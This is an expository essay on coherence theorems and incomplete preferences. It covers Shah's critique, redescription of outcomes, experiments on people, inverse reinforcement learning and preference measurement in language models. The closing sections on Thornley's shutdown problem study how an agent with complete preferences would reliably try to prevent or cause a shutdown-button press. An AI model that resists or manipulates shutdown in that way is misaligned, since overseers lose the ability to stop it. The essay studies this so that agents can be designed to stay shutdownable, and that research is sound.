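In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this freedom to argue against the claim that coherence makes advanced AI pursue goals. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after any history of observations and actions. At each step, we score 1 if the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Over T steps the policy scores T, and any departure from it scores less. This utility function covers the whole policy, including what the agent would do after histories it never reaches. If the agent sometimes chooses at random, we can score 1 for any action it might take.

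The construction needs a small change when the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the policy is to switch itself off at the third step, for a total of 3 points. If the agent stayed on instead, it would lose one point at that step, but it could then follow the policy in the later histories and collect many more. To prevent this, the utility function can score nothing after the first departure from the policy, so that staying on gives a total of only 2.

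One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. By this construction it maximises expected utility perfectly, yet nobody would say it has a goal. So being able to describe an agent as a utility maximiser doesn't tell us that it pursues anything. Shah made a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. A function might give 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly give 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong but almost harmless. He did think people might well build AI with goals, but his reasons didn't come from the theorems.

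Even Shah's critics mostly accepted the construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later said he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used. Grace disagreed with Shah, arguing that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

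#### Restricting utility to final states

The obvious reply to Shah is to forbid utility functions over histories. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) assigns values only to the state at some final time. Its world moves from state to state in discrete steps. The agent's action can depend on the time and the current state, and the action and current state together determine the next state.

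The taxi rider shows what this restriction does. Suppose she has $20 and time for one more ride, which can take her to either of the other cities. Her plan is to ride to San Francisco if she is in San Jose, to Oakland if she is in San Francisco, and to San Jose if she is in Oakland. Since she could also stay where she is, a function over final states that explains the plan needs

u(San Francisco, $10) ≥ u(San Jose, $20),

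u(Oakland, $10) ≥ u(San Francisco, $20),

u(San Jose, $10) ≥ u(Oakland, $20).

If she values money, each city is better with $20 than with $10. Chaining the inequalities together then implies that San Jose with $10 is better than San Jose with $20, which is a contradiction. Any one of the rides could be explained on its own, because she might simply love San Francisco. The contradiction appears only when we compare what she would do from all three cities, so an observer who sees only her last ride cannot detect it.

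The plan's failure also depends on the rides costing money. If they were free, a function that gave all three cities the same utility would satisfy all three inequalities, and her plan would pass. To rule the plan out, the observer must therefore restrict utility to final states and also either know of some resource that she values or refuse to accept ties as explanations.

Shah grants that such assumptions give the claim content and are often easy to find for a particular system. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we can ask whether it wastes any. He objects to arguments that start only from an agent's intelligence, without saying what counts as a resource or whether the agent cares how it spends it. One possible reply is that designers who grade an AI on its results will tend to train out any preference for going in circles. This seems to me a good reason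 to expect preferences about results, but it is a claim about training, and Shah's point was that the argument needs an added assumption of this kind.

The restriction also fails if the observer describes final states in enough detail. At the end of her loop, the taxi rider has three receipts and remembers the trip. A utility function over complete final states can assign higher utility to states with the receipts, and so depend on the history. To prevent this, the observer has to leave such traces out of the description and needs a reason for doing so.

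### Which differences matter

Redescribing outcomes also weakens the strictest test, full equivalence, which requires one utility function that gives the right permitted options on every menu. In Thornley's pattern, an agent reliably takes better-paid teaching over teaching, but might take either option when carpentry is paired with one of them. No ranking of the jobs fits this pattern. But suppose that "teaching, chosen when carpentry was available" is a different outcome from "teaching, chosen when better-paid teaching was available". The observer can then assign an option on a menu 1 if the agent might choose it from that menu, and 0 if not. This one function gives the right permitted options on every menu, for any agent that might choose at least one option from each.

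John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes Maurice, whose preferences appear circular. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. The circle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

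No choice could reveal whether Maurice prefers a day at home having refused the mountains or a day at home having refused Rome, because nobody can offer him the two as alternatives. Redescription by menu is so powerful because it takes comparisons that could have conflicted and replaces them with ones that never come up.

Broome's limit is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can therefore treat the two days at home as different outcomes, and so avoid circular preferences, only if it is reasonable to mind being a coward. With this limit, requiring consistency rules out some preferences again. But the observer needs a view about which preferences are rational before testing whether anyone's are consistent, and someone who thinks preferences can't be rationally criticised can't apply the limit.

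In one of Petersen's cases, a woman gives up teaching at her old salary for carpentry. She must then refuse an unexpected offer to teach at a lower salary, although she could have taken either that offer or carpentry if she had never been a teacher. A utility function over jobs and their salaries can't reproduce both facts, but a function can if going back for less than she gave up counts as a separate, worse outcome. People can disagree about whether it is rational to mind going back for less. Many would mind, and for them the pattern is no evidence of a gap in her preferences. Someone who thinks she should ignore what she gave up will say that it is the same job at the same salary, and that her preferences still have a gap.

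#### The second-largest slice

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes someone who likes cake but, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices are left, she takes the small one. This violates Set Contraction, because she chose the medium slice from the larger menu and it is still available. A utility function over sizes can fit both choices only if it ties the small and medium slices, and even a tie wouldn't explain why she reliably takes the medium slice from the first menu and the small one from the second.

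Suppose the outcome includes whether the slice was the largest on offer. We could then assign the small, medium and large slices utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and subtract 5 from whichever is the largest. With all three slices on offer, the totals are 1, 2 and −2, so she takes the medium one. With only the small and medium slices, the totals are 1 and −3, so she takes the small one. If someone adds an enormous slice to the original three, the function predicts that she will take the large one.

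A function built by giving 1 to whatever she chose from each menu couldn't have predicted this, because it can't be built until she has chosen. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without reference to something outside them, such as the person's aims or the norms she follows. Taken as a limit on redescription, this lets the observer include a feature of the menu if there is independent evidence that the person cares about it. Broome's limit depends on what it is reasonable to care about, so the two limits can differ on whether to count a sincere but pointless aversion.

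### Preferences about the steps in between

The commenter who questioned Petersen under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised the same problem about sequences of choices. The commenter thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is well justified only for preferences over final outcomes. If an example also involves preferences over intermediate states, we can attribute the odd behaviour to those preferences instead of to a gap. The theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are, but the commenter is right that a taste for variety along the way could look like a gap.

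Petersen answered by counting everything the agent ends up with as the outcome. In the tree where the agent picks twice and keeps both items, its preferences are over pairs, and no intermediate state is left outside the outcome. He then assumed that these preferences are *separable*, meaning that they come from preferences over single items. The agent weakly prefers one pair to another exactly when the items can be matched so that each item in the first pair is at least as preferred as its partner in the second.

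The matching may ignore the order of the picks. The part-time worker, for example, prefers the pair B+ and A+ to the pair A and B, because she prefers B+ to B and A+ to A. If we had to match the jobs in order, we would compare B+ with A and A+ with B, and she has a gap in both cases. She would then have no preference between the pairs, and A with B would be permitted.

Without separability, an observer can suppose that she ranks any pair top, including A with B. Suppose she loses a childcare benefit if she earns the better rate for either half of the week. She might then reasonably like A with B best, even though she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B when she has only one job. Her preferences over single jobs don't limit her preferences over pairs unless we assume some connection between the two.

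Given separability, the observer also cannot explain the agent's permitted set as a tie between whole pairs, because no complete ranking of jobs makes all three permitted pairs best. The commenter agreed that an incomplete description predicts such an agent better.

Separability is more plausible if she takes A+ over A whatever job fills the other half of her week. Checking this again requires choices that she didn't make in her one run. With real careers, separability could easily fail, since someone who has taught for half a week may want to do something else for the rest of it.

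### Rewards for each step

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward after each step, have studied a precise version of this problem. A *Markov* reward depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. It shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives an efficient algorithm that, in a finite environment, constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

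One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states. The two policies that repeat the same action are therefore optimal too, although the task forbids them.

The part-time worker's week has this structure. If separate rewards for each half of the week make her three permitted pairs optimal, they make A with B optimal as well. But if the state in the second half records which job she took in the first, the reward can be lower for taking B after A than for her other choices, so that A with B is no longer optimal. Here too, what a function can express depends on how much history the state description includes.

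*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) later went beyond such examples of failure and gave an exact condition. A Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences over histories if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further axiom about how preferences change when the same step is added to the start of each history. One of the four is completeness, so preferences that leave some histories unranked don't qualify. In a single environment, a reward may still permit the same behaviour as such preferences do, as it does for the part-time worker once the state records her first job.

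### What the observer has to settle first

When the woman in the small decision tree keeps her teaching post at the old salary, her run fails the test if outcomes are only jobs and the observer knows that she prefers the higher salary. The same run passes if outcomes also include whether she ever left the school, and she would hate to leave her pupils even for a term.

So the observer has to say which outcomes the preferences are about and which preferences are known, and the known preferences must be about those same outcomes. Knowing that she prefers A+ to A as jobs doesn't settle how she ranks A+ after an absence against A without one. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) study whether someone can justify a set of decisions when the states of the world and the utilities are given. With the utilities given, the observer can't justify a decision by redescribing its outcome. In the single-run test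 the beliefs are given but the utilities are not, so much depends on how the observer describes the outcomes.

The observer must decide whether a utility function explains a choice if it only ties the chosen option with others. If a tie is enough and no strict preferences are known, a function that gives everything the same number explains every run. If a tie is not enough, no function over jobs fits someone who takes A one day and B the next from the same menu, even if she is indifferent between them. The observer must also decide whether the function has to tie every pair between which the agent has no preference. If it does, the woman with gaps in her preferences has no utility function even before she chooses. If it only has to respect her strict preferences, her choices can still fit one.

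## Which model predicts the next choice

It is usually easy to find a utility function that explains an agent's past choices, but harder to find one that also fits what the agent does next. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen called prediction the nontrivial task. The commenter agreed that models with gaps in the agent's preferences help with prediction. If an agent takes B+ over A and then has to choose between A+ and B, an observer predicts better by leaving open that it will take B. They disagreed about whether gaps help someone designing an agent.

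Suppose the woman does casual work, and every Monday chooses between a week of teaching at the better rate (A+) and a week of carpentry at the ordinary rate (B). On the first Monday she chooses carpentry. Utilities of 2 for B and 1 for A+ explain this choice and imply that she will choose carpentry again, but on the second Monday she chooses teaching.

The observer can make the function fit both weeks by giving both jobs the same number. On the third Monday the workshop offers the better rate (B+). She prefers B+ to B, and the repaired function ranks B equal to A+, so it implies that she will certainly take the carpentry. But she teaches again. This time the observer can't repair the function, because no ranking that puts B+ above B fits both the first week and the third.

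A model with gaps between teaching and carpentry allowed all three choices in advance, but it also allowed every other sequence she could have chosen in those three weeks.

### How much a set of options predicts

A model that permits every option on a menu can't be wrong, but it doesn't help predict what she will choose next. The model with gaps is more useful on a menu of A, A+ and B, because it rules out A.

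In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score that rewards accuracy and penalises vagueness. It is the share of choices a theory gets right minus the share of possible choices it allows. On the menu of three, the model with gaps is always right and allows two options out of three, so it scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A ranking with B at the top allows only one option, so it scores q − 1/3 if she takes the carpentry with frequency q.

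The ranking therefore scores higher than the model with gaps if she takes the carpentry more than two thirds of the time. If she tosses a fair coin, the ranking scores only 1/6, which is less than the model with gaps. On a menu of just A+ and B, the model with gaps scores 0, and the ranking scores higher if she favours carpentry at all. So a simple ranking can better predict an agent with strong habits, even if the agent's preferences have gaps.

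The size of the gaps matters too. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure a gap by comparing a bet on an event with lotteries for the same prizes. If an agent ranks the bet neither above nor below any lottery with a winning chance between 40 and 55 per cent, the measure is 0.15. In a simple model of investment, they show that wider gaps make it harder to predict what an investor will hold. Wider gaps also make her slower to respond when prices change, and an observer can predict this.

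Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) assumes inertia of this kind. It describes people who have a whole set of probability distributions and leave the status quo only for something that is better under every distribution in the set. Bewley accepted that his model explains only some behaviour. A person acts on the preferences she has, but she may also make choices that reflect no preference. Those choices may be erratic and even intransitive. In his view, they seem irrational only if someone tries to infer unchanging goals from them.

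Michael Mandler argued in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005) that intransitive choices can come from rational preferences with gaps. Suppose the woman keeps whatever job she has unless she prefers the new one. As a teacher on ordinary pay, she turns down carpentry. As a carpenter, she turns down better-paid teaching. As a teacher again, she accepts a rise. She has then chosen A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. Her choices go round in a circle, but her preferences don't, and nobody can use the circle to lead her into a worse job, because she moves only to jobs she prefers. (She can still miss a better one, like the pizza-sharers with their vetoes.)

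An observer who knows which job she holds can predict all three choices from her preferences and her habit of keeping her current job. No ranking of the jobs fits all three. The model with gaps therefore predicts much more once the observer adds a rule for what she does when she has no preference.

With some rules of this kind, an observer can't detect the gaps in a person's preferences from her choices. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, describe each option by a lower and an upper utility. A person prefers one option to another if its lower utility is above the other's upper utility, and can't rank the two if their ranges overlap. Suppose teaching is worth between 4 and 8 to her and carpentry between 5 and 9. Her greatest possible regret is 9 − 4 = 5 if she teaches and 8 − 5 = 3 if she takes the carpentry. If she minimises her greatest possible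 regret, she therefore takes the carpentry.

With two options, this rule always selects the one whose range has the higher midpoint, here 7 against 6, so she chooses exactly as if her utilities were those midpoints. The rule makes the prediction definite, but a single utility function would predict these two-option choices just as well.

### A new ranking for each choice

Choices can also vary because the agent's ranking changes. In a *random-utility model*, the agent randomly draws a complete ranking before each choice and picks the available option that ranks highest. Economists have used these models since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, often to study large numbers of people who each choose once. For a single agent, two rankings are enough to reproduce the pattern that Thornley thought no utility maximiser would show.

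| Ranking drawn, best first | Choice from A and A+ | Choice from A and B | Choice from A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ | A | A+ |
| B, A+, A | A+ | B | B |

If the two rankings are equally likely, the agent always takes A+ over A and splits its choices evenly on the other two menus. An agent with gaps makes the same choices at the same rates if it settles each gap with a fair coin. On a menu of all three options, both agents take A+ half the time and B half the time. The two-menu test therefore rules out a single ranking, but it doesn't show that the agent has gaps.

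Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people in many experiments choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often read this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. A random-utility model can account for these changes by dropping only the assumption that preferences are stable.

The two models can make different predictions on larger menus. In a random-utility model, adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, because an option that isn't at the top of a list can't move to the top when the list gets longer. An agent with gaps in its preferences can break this rule. Suppose the woman has no preference between a town school, a village school and the workshop, and takes each a third of the time. Then another school makes an offer that she prefers to both of the other schools but can't compare with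 the workshop. If she now tosses a fair coin between the new school and the workshop, her chance of taking the workshop rises from a third to a half.

But gaps don't force her to choose this way. She might first toss a coin between teaching and carpentry and only then look at the schools. Her chance of taking the carpentry would stay at a half after the new offer, and a random-utility model would fit.

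Sequences of choices offer another test. Suppose the agent holds A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A−. Before each choice, a random-utility agent draws one of two rankings with equal chances, A > A− > B or B > A > A−, and it doesn't foresee that its ranking may change. It swaps A for B half the time, and after that swap it trades B for A− half the time, so it ends with A− in one case out of four. An agent that follows Petersen's rule never ends with A−, because A− is worse than the A it gave up. This test works only if the random-utility agent draws a new ranking between the two swaps, since an agent that keeps one ranking throughout never ends with A− either.

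The same set of utility functions can describe a ranking that changes or a ranking with a gap. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, imagines someone who prefers wine in some moods and beer in others, and who has to choose between a wine tasting and a beer festival a month from now. In either mood he has a complete ranking, but when choosing in advance he has to consider both utility functions. To find a gap, an experimenter therefore has to learn what people can rank at the moment they choose. Several experimenters have tried this by letting people postpone the choice, mix the options or delegate the choice.

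### Experiments on people

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked subjects to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone the decision at a small cost. For example, if a subject pays to postpone whenever the sure amount is between €4 and €5, they conclude that she can't rank those amounts against the lottery. They measured the width of this range as a fraction of the difference between the lottery's two prizes, so it would be 0.1 if the prizes were €10 and nothing. They found that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that subjects still appeared risk-averse when this incompleteness was taken into account.

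But people with complete rankings can also have a reason to wait. Suppose Qiu's drinker is equally likely to be in either mood, and the event that suits his mood is worth 1 to him and the other 0. He gets 0.5 on average if he chooses now and 1 if he waits until he knows his mood. He would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to wait, even though he will have a complete ranking when he decides. Learning more about the options would be another reason to wait.

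Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered subjects a mixture instead of a delay. Subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball, drawn from an urn with unknown contents, with lotteries that had known chances of winning the same prize. They could choose the bet, the lottery or the mixture, in which a random device picked one or the other with equal chances. A person with a complete ranking can be indifferent between the bet and at most one of the lotteries, so ties alone don't explain why someone would choose the mixture for several.

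She might want the mixture as a hedge against the unknown odds. To test for this, Cettolin and Riedl charged for the mixture. Someone with complete preferences who wants the hedge should pay at least a little to keep it, whereas someone who can't rank the two options has no reason to pay. According to Karni and Vierø, about half of the subjects chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay for it. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also reports that mistakes and distorted probabilities don't account for the pattern, and that it persisted when the prize changed. But if the hedge is worth less to her than the price, she would refuse to pay even with complete preferences, so her refusal isn't evidence of a gap in them.

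Qiu let people choose the proportions of a mixture of two payments, €20 in a month's time and between €11 and €20 immediately. The median weight on the later payment was 1 when the immediate one was €15 or less, then fell to 0.955 at €16, 0.87 at €17, 0.65 at €18, 0.45 at €19 and zero at €20. The intermediate medians could not have occurred if everyone had chosen one payment outright, so a substantial number of people must have wanted to mix.

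In Qiu's model, people mix because they have several utility functions and combine them cautiously. But the combined utility ranks all the mixtures, so a person who follows the model behaves as if she had complete preferences and a taste for mixing. The experiment is evidence of that taste, but it doesn't by itself establish that people's preferences have gaps.

#### A test that hedging can't pass

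Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed their experiment to rule out hedging as well. Subjects saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. For each bet, they stated what known chance of winning the same prize they considered equivalent, and they could give a range. The experimenters then drew a lottery at random. The subject received the lottery if its winning chance was above her range, the bet if it was below, and one or the other with equal chances if it was inside. In a separate question, subjects chose between the two bets and could mix them in any proportion.

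A standard expected-utility maximiser gives a single number for each bet, and her two numbers add up to 1. Someone who judges each bet by the worst probability she thinks possible also gives single numbers, but hers may add up to less than 1. Halevy and colleagues give the example of a subject who reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets and mixes them equally. Neither kind of model fits her answers, nor do much more general models of complete preferences with a taste for hedging.

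A calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a lottery gives her a 54 per cent chance of the prize, and her ranges mean she finds an equal mixture of this lottery with either bet at least as good as the lottery itself. The mixture with the left-hand bet gives her a 77 per cent chance of the prize if the left shape is larger and a 27 per cent chance if the right one is. The mixture with the right-hand bet gives her a 27 per cent chance if the left shape is larger and a 77 per cent chance if the right one is.

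If she likes hedging, an equal combination of the two mixtures must also be at least as good as the lottery. But this combination gives her a 52 per cent chance of the prize whichever shape is larger, and she can't rank that as highly as a 54 per cent chance of the same prize. If she has a gap, there is no conflict, because her ranges mean only that she doesn't prefer the lottery to the mixtures, not that she ranks the mixtures as highly.

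Many choices in the experiment fitted standard expected utility. Those that didn't almost never fitted the common models with several probability distributions, and often didn't fit the much more general class either. Many people made choices outside even that class in some of their decisions but not in others. They also tended to take longer over the rounds in which they gave a range, which suggests that the ranges weren't careless. I find this the most convincing of the experiments, because it doesn't depend on how much anyone would pay for a delay or a hedge. However, the gaps it found concern uncertain beliefs. Every subject wanted to bet on the larger shape but could be unsure which it was, whereas the woman choosing between teaching and carpentry knows what both jobs involve.

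#### Forcing a choice

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2024) asked subjects to compare gambles over money and let them report when they could not rank a pair. An algorithm then estimated each subject's preferences from the answers and chose for them. About 40 per cent of the subjects reported being unable to rank some pairs, though they did so infrequently. When the experimenters forced them to choose, their choices became less consistent.

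Halevy and colleagues object that subjects had no strict incentive to answer truthfully, and that subjects couldn't teach the algorithm to randomise if that was what they most wanted. They also describe experiments by Costa-Gomes and others (2022) and by Gerasimou (2025), which compare people who may put off a choice with people who have to choose. Forced choices are less consistent in these experiments too. This would be expected if people who have to choose settle gaps in their preferences arbitrarily. It would also happen if people learn their own tastes during the experiment, and Costa-Gomes and his colleagues found some evidence of that.

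### What an election can reveal

Many data sets contain only one choice from each person. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 choose carpentry and 40 choose teaching. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that these totals give only upper limits on how many people prefer each job, 60 for carpentry and 40 for teaching. The number who can't rank the two jobs could be anything from 0, if everyone prefers the job they chose, to 100.

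To narrow this range, Beresteanu and Rigotti looked for something that affects people's choices without affecting their preferences. They used the order of names on the ballot, which in Ohio changes from one precinct to the next. In the 2018 elections to the state's Supreme Court, the ballot also left out the candidates' parties. They studied Lorain County, where 116,231 people voted. In the contest between Craig Baldwin and Michael Donnelly, they estimated that Donnelly received 67.5 per cent of the vote where his name came first and 64.9 per cent where it came second.

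A voter who prefers Donnelly votes for him in either position, so at most 64.9 per cent prefer him. Similarly, at most 32.5 per cent prefer Baldwin, his share where Donnelly was listed first. These add up to 97.4 per cent, so at least 2.6 per cent preferred neither. In the other contest, name order moved the result by 3.3 points, so at least 3.3 per cent preferred neither. Both figures are minimums, and the data don't rule out that every voter preferred neither.

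About a quarter of voters left these two contests blank, while no more than about 5 per cent skipped any of the statewide contests that showed the candidates' parties. Beresteanu and Rigotti find it plausible that those who abstained couldn't compare the candidates, but the abstainers may instead not have cared who won.

A random-utility model can't explain the effect of the order unless the order influences which ranking a voter draws. But a few voters with a preference might have ticked the first name without thinking, and exact ties would also have produced the effect. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that ties never happen, treat the estimates as exact, and leave statistical error for later work. The effect was rather small over the whole state and negative in some counties, so I would not put much weight on the 2.6 per cent. The reasoning is more useful than the number, because it can be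 used to detect people with no preference without observing anyone twice.

Gaps in preferences also change what one can predict about a group. Suppose that 20 out of 100 workers prefer carpentry, 30 prefer teaching and 50 can't rank them. If 40 of those 50 happen to choose carpentry, 60 workers choose it in total. The workshop then raises its pay slightly, and 5 of the undecided workers come to prefer carpentry. If only 20 of the remaining 45 now happen to choose it, the total falls to 45. If every worker could rank the two jobs and their preferences didn't otherwise change, a pay rise could never make carpentry less popular. As Beresteanu and Rigotti point out, someone who sees numbers fall after such a policy can't conclude that it was badly designed.

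### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists face the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) notes that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. It therefore adds criteria, such as favouring reward functions under which departing from the observed behaviour would greatly reduce the agent's reward.

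Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the problem is worse when the agent may be irrational. An agent that competently maximises a reward can behave the same way as one that competently minimises the negative of that reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one.

Skalse and Abate (2025) studied agents that discount the future at a varying rate, as people often seem to. Even an observer who knows everything such an agent would do in its environment generally can't recover enough of its reward to work out which behaviour would be optimal for it. These results are about identifying which of many complete rewards is correct, but an agent with gaps has no single correct reward to find.

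A common method treats variation in behaviour as noise around a fixed utility function. Under the usual logistic rule, the odds of choosing x over y are e^(u(x) − u(y)). Suppose the woman chooses A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, but always chooses A+ over A. The even splits require all three utilities to be equal, so the model predicts that she will choose A+ over A only half the time.

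A compromise doesn't help much. If we choose the utilities so that she takes A+ over A 95 per cent of the time and put B halfway between them, the model predicts that she will take A+ over B about 81 per cent of the time, but she actually does so half the time. The random-utility model avoids this error because A and A+ move up and down together in its rankings, which they can't do when each choice has its own separate noise.

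### Preferences measured in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. More capable models gave more decisive answers, and a utility function fitted those answers better. This is evidence that one set of utilities can predict many of a model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the model has no gaps in its preferences, because the format requires it to pick one of the two outcomes every time.

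The model compares each pair of outcomes in both orders so that order effects cancel. If it always picks the outcome listed first, its answers average to an even split, and the two outcomes get nearly equal fitted utilities. The average can't show whether the model is indifferent between the outcomes or unable to rank them.

The fitted utilities also allow for noise. Each outcome has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and the model chooses whichever outcome gets the higher draw. This can hide a gap in the preferences by representing it as a large uncertainty about one outcome. Suppose A has mean 0 and A+ has mean 1, each with standard deviation 0.3, while B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 5. The model then chooses A+ over A about 99 per cent of the time, but splits almost evenly between B and either of them.

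The fitted model can't match the choices among all four outcomes of the standard example. If B+ has mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation as B, the model takes B+ over B only 56 per cent of the time. To make this choice reliable, we would have to raise the mean of B+ so far that the model also took B+ over A+ nearly every time. Forced pairwise choices can therefore rule out this kind of model, provided the tester repeats them and includes slightly improved versions of both outcomes. If a language model reliably picks the improved version of each outcome but splits evenly between A-type and B-type outcomes, it doesn't have one utility function with independent noise. It might have gaps in its preferences, or its ranking might change from one conversation to the next.

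Even this test misses a gap that a model always settles the same way, like the woman who takes carpentry out of habit. It is also hard to tell what the test has measured if a model's answers depend on the wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that language models' expressed preferences are highly unstable across question formats. An even or uneven split between two outcomes may therefore reflect the format more than the outcomes.

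A tester could learn more by asking how much a gamble's payoffs must change before someone can rank it. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) proposes a way to do this without forcing a choice between two fixed options. Suppose someone has 1 for certain and considers a gamble that pays 0 or 2. The tester asks how much must be added to both payoffs before she finds the gamble at least as good as what she has, and how much must be subtracted before she finds it no better. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, both answers are 0.5, so she can't compare the gamble with the certain payment if its payoffs rise or fall by less than that. If her preferences were complete, both questions would lead to the same adjusted gamble.

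A tester could ask a language model the same two questions about any pair of outcomes that money or some other resource can improve. Both answers would have to come from the same conversation. If the model's ranking changes between conversations, each conversation may have its own single switching point, and a tester who pooled the answers would mistake the spread of those points for a gap.

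## Whether a safer agent needs gaps or only a suitable utility function

Even if a model with gaps predicts an agent best, a designer can ask why anyone should build an agent with gaps. If a utility function would have led to the same actions, the designer could have installed that function at the start. The gaps would then have added only uncertainty about which permitted action the agent would take.

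A related objection is that a gap is only a ranking without a tie-breaker. An agent that has to act must have some way of picking between options it doesn't rank. Once we specify both that method and its preferences, we know what it will choose from every menu, and there seems to be no gap left.

Thornley answers both objections by considering what an agent will pay for. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) imagines a shop that gives you a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between any of the flavours. For a dollar, the man behind the counter will bias the wheel towards whichever one you name. You would turn him down, although you would have named a flavour if he had asked you to choose. So a tie-breaker can determine what you choose without giving you any reason to pay for it, whereas a strict preference normally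 gives you a reason to pay at least a little.

Thornley wants an AI to treat the time of its shutdown as you treat the flavours. It may shut down early or late, but it should never give up anything to make one more likely than the other.

### The shutdown theorems

In 2024 Thornley described the *shutdown problem* as that of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The theorem has six premises:

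- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it likes one lottery at least as much as another, it likes a higher chance of the first at least as much as a lower chance.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between lotteries when it is indifferent between them.
- It works backwards, predicting its later choices to see what each present action would lead to.
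- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Suppose such an agent prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button to what it expects if somebody does. Working backwards, it treats its three actions as different mixtures of those two prospects. It prefers the mixture with the lowest chance of a press and has no objection to the tampering itself, so it reliably tries to prevent the press. If it instead prefers what it expects after a press, it reliably tries to cause one.

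The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two prospects. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only if the prospects tie exactly, and any small improvement to one of them would break the tie and lead the agent to interfere with the button. Thornley's second theorem adds completeness as a premise and shows more generally that an agent that distinguishes between enough outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Petersen argued in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that if completeness and the other premises rule out an agent that is both useful and shutdownable, and usefulness requires the other premises, then such an agent must have gaps in its preferences.

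A third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. Suppose an agent gets 1 for every further step that it runs and nothing after it shuts down. Its future steps are together worth 1 if it discounts each step by half, and 9 if it discounts each step by only a tenth. Raising the chance that it keeps running by 40 percentage points is then worth 0.4 to the less patient agent and 3.6 to the more patient one.

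### What it takes to refuse

An example shows how much is required for an agent to refuse to pay. Suppose shutting down early is worth s to an agent, and running on is worth 10 or 20, depending on the task. By default, it has a 50 per cent chance of running on. It can pay 1, which it loses whatever happens next, to raise that chance to 90 per cent or lower it to 10 per cent.

If continuing to run is worth v, raising the chance of it gains 0.4(v − s) − 1 in expected utility, and lowering that chance gains 0.4(s − v) − 1. The agent refuses both offers only if neither number is positive, so s must be within 2.5 of v. This means s must be between 7.5 and 12.5 when the task is worth 10, and between 17.5 and 22.5 when it is worth 20, so no single value of s makes the agent refuse both offers in both cases.

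An agent may turn down two offers, one to pay to keep running and one to pay to shut down early. If its task is worth 10 that day, an observer can explain both refusals by setting s, the utility of early shutdown, to 10. If the task is worth 20, setting s to 20 works. But a maximiser with s at 10 would pay to keep running when the task is worth 20, and one with s at 20 would pay to shut down when the task is worth 10. So a designer who wants an agent that refuses both offers on both days can't use a utility function that gives early shutdown a fixed value.

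Suppose a fair coin decides which task the agent gets, and the agent knows this in advance and refuses to pay either way. Each of its two possible runs passes the single-run test, but its plan fails the plan test. The earlier coin-toss example with jobs had the same structure. The Caprice Rule forbade the plan in that example, but an agent of the kind Thornley wants would follow this one.

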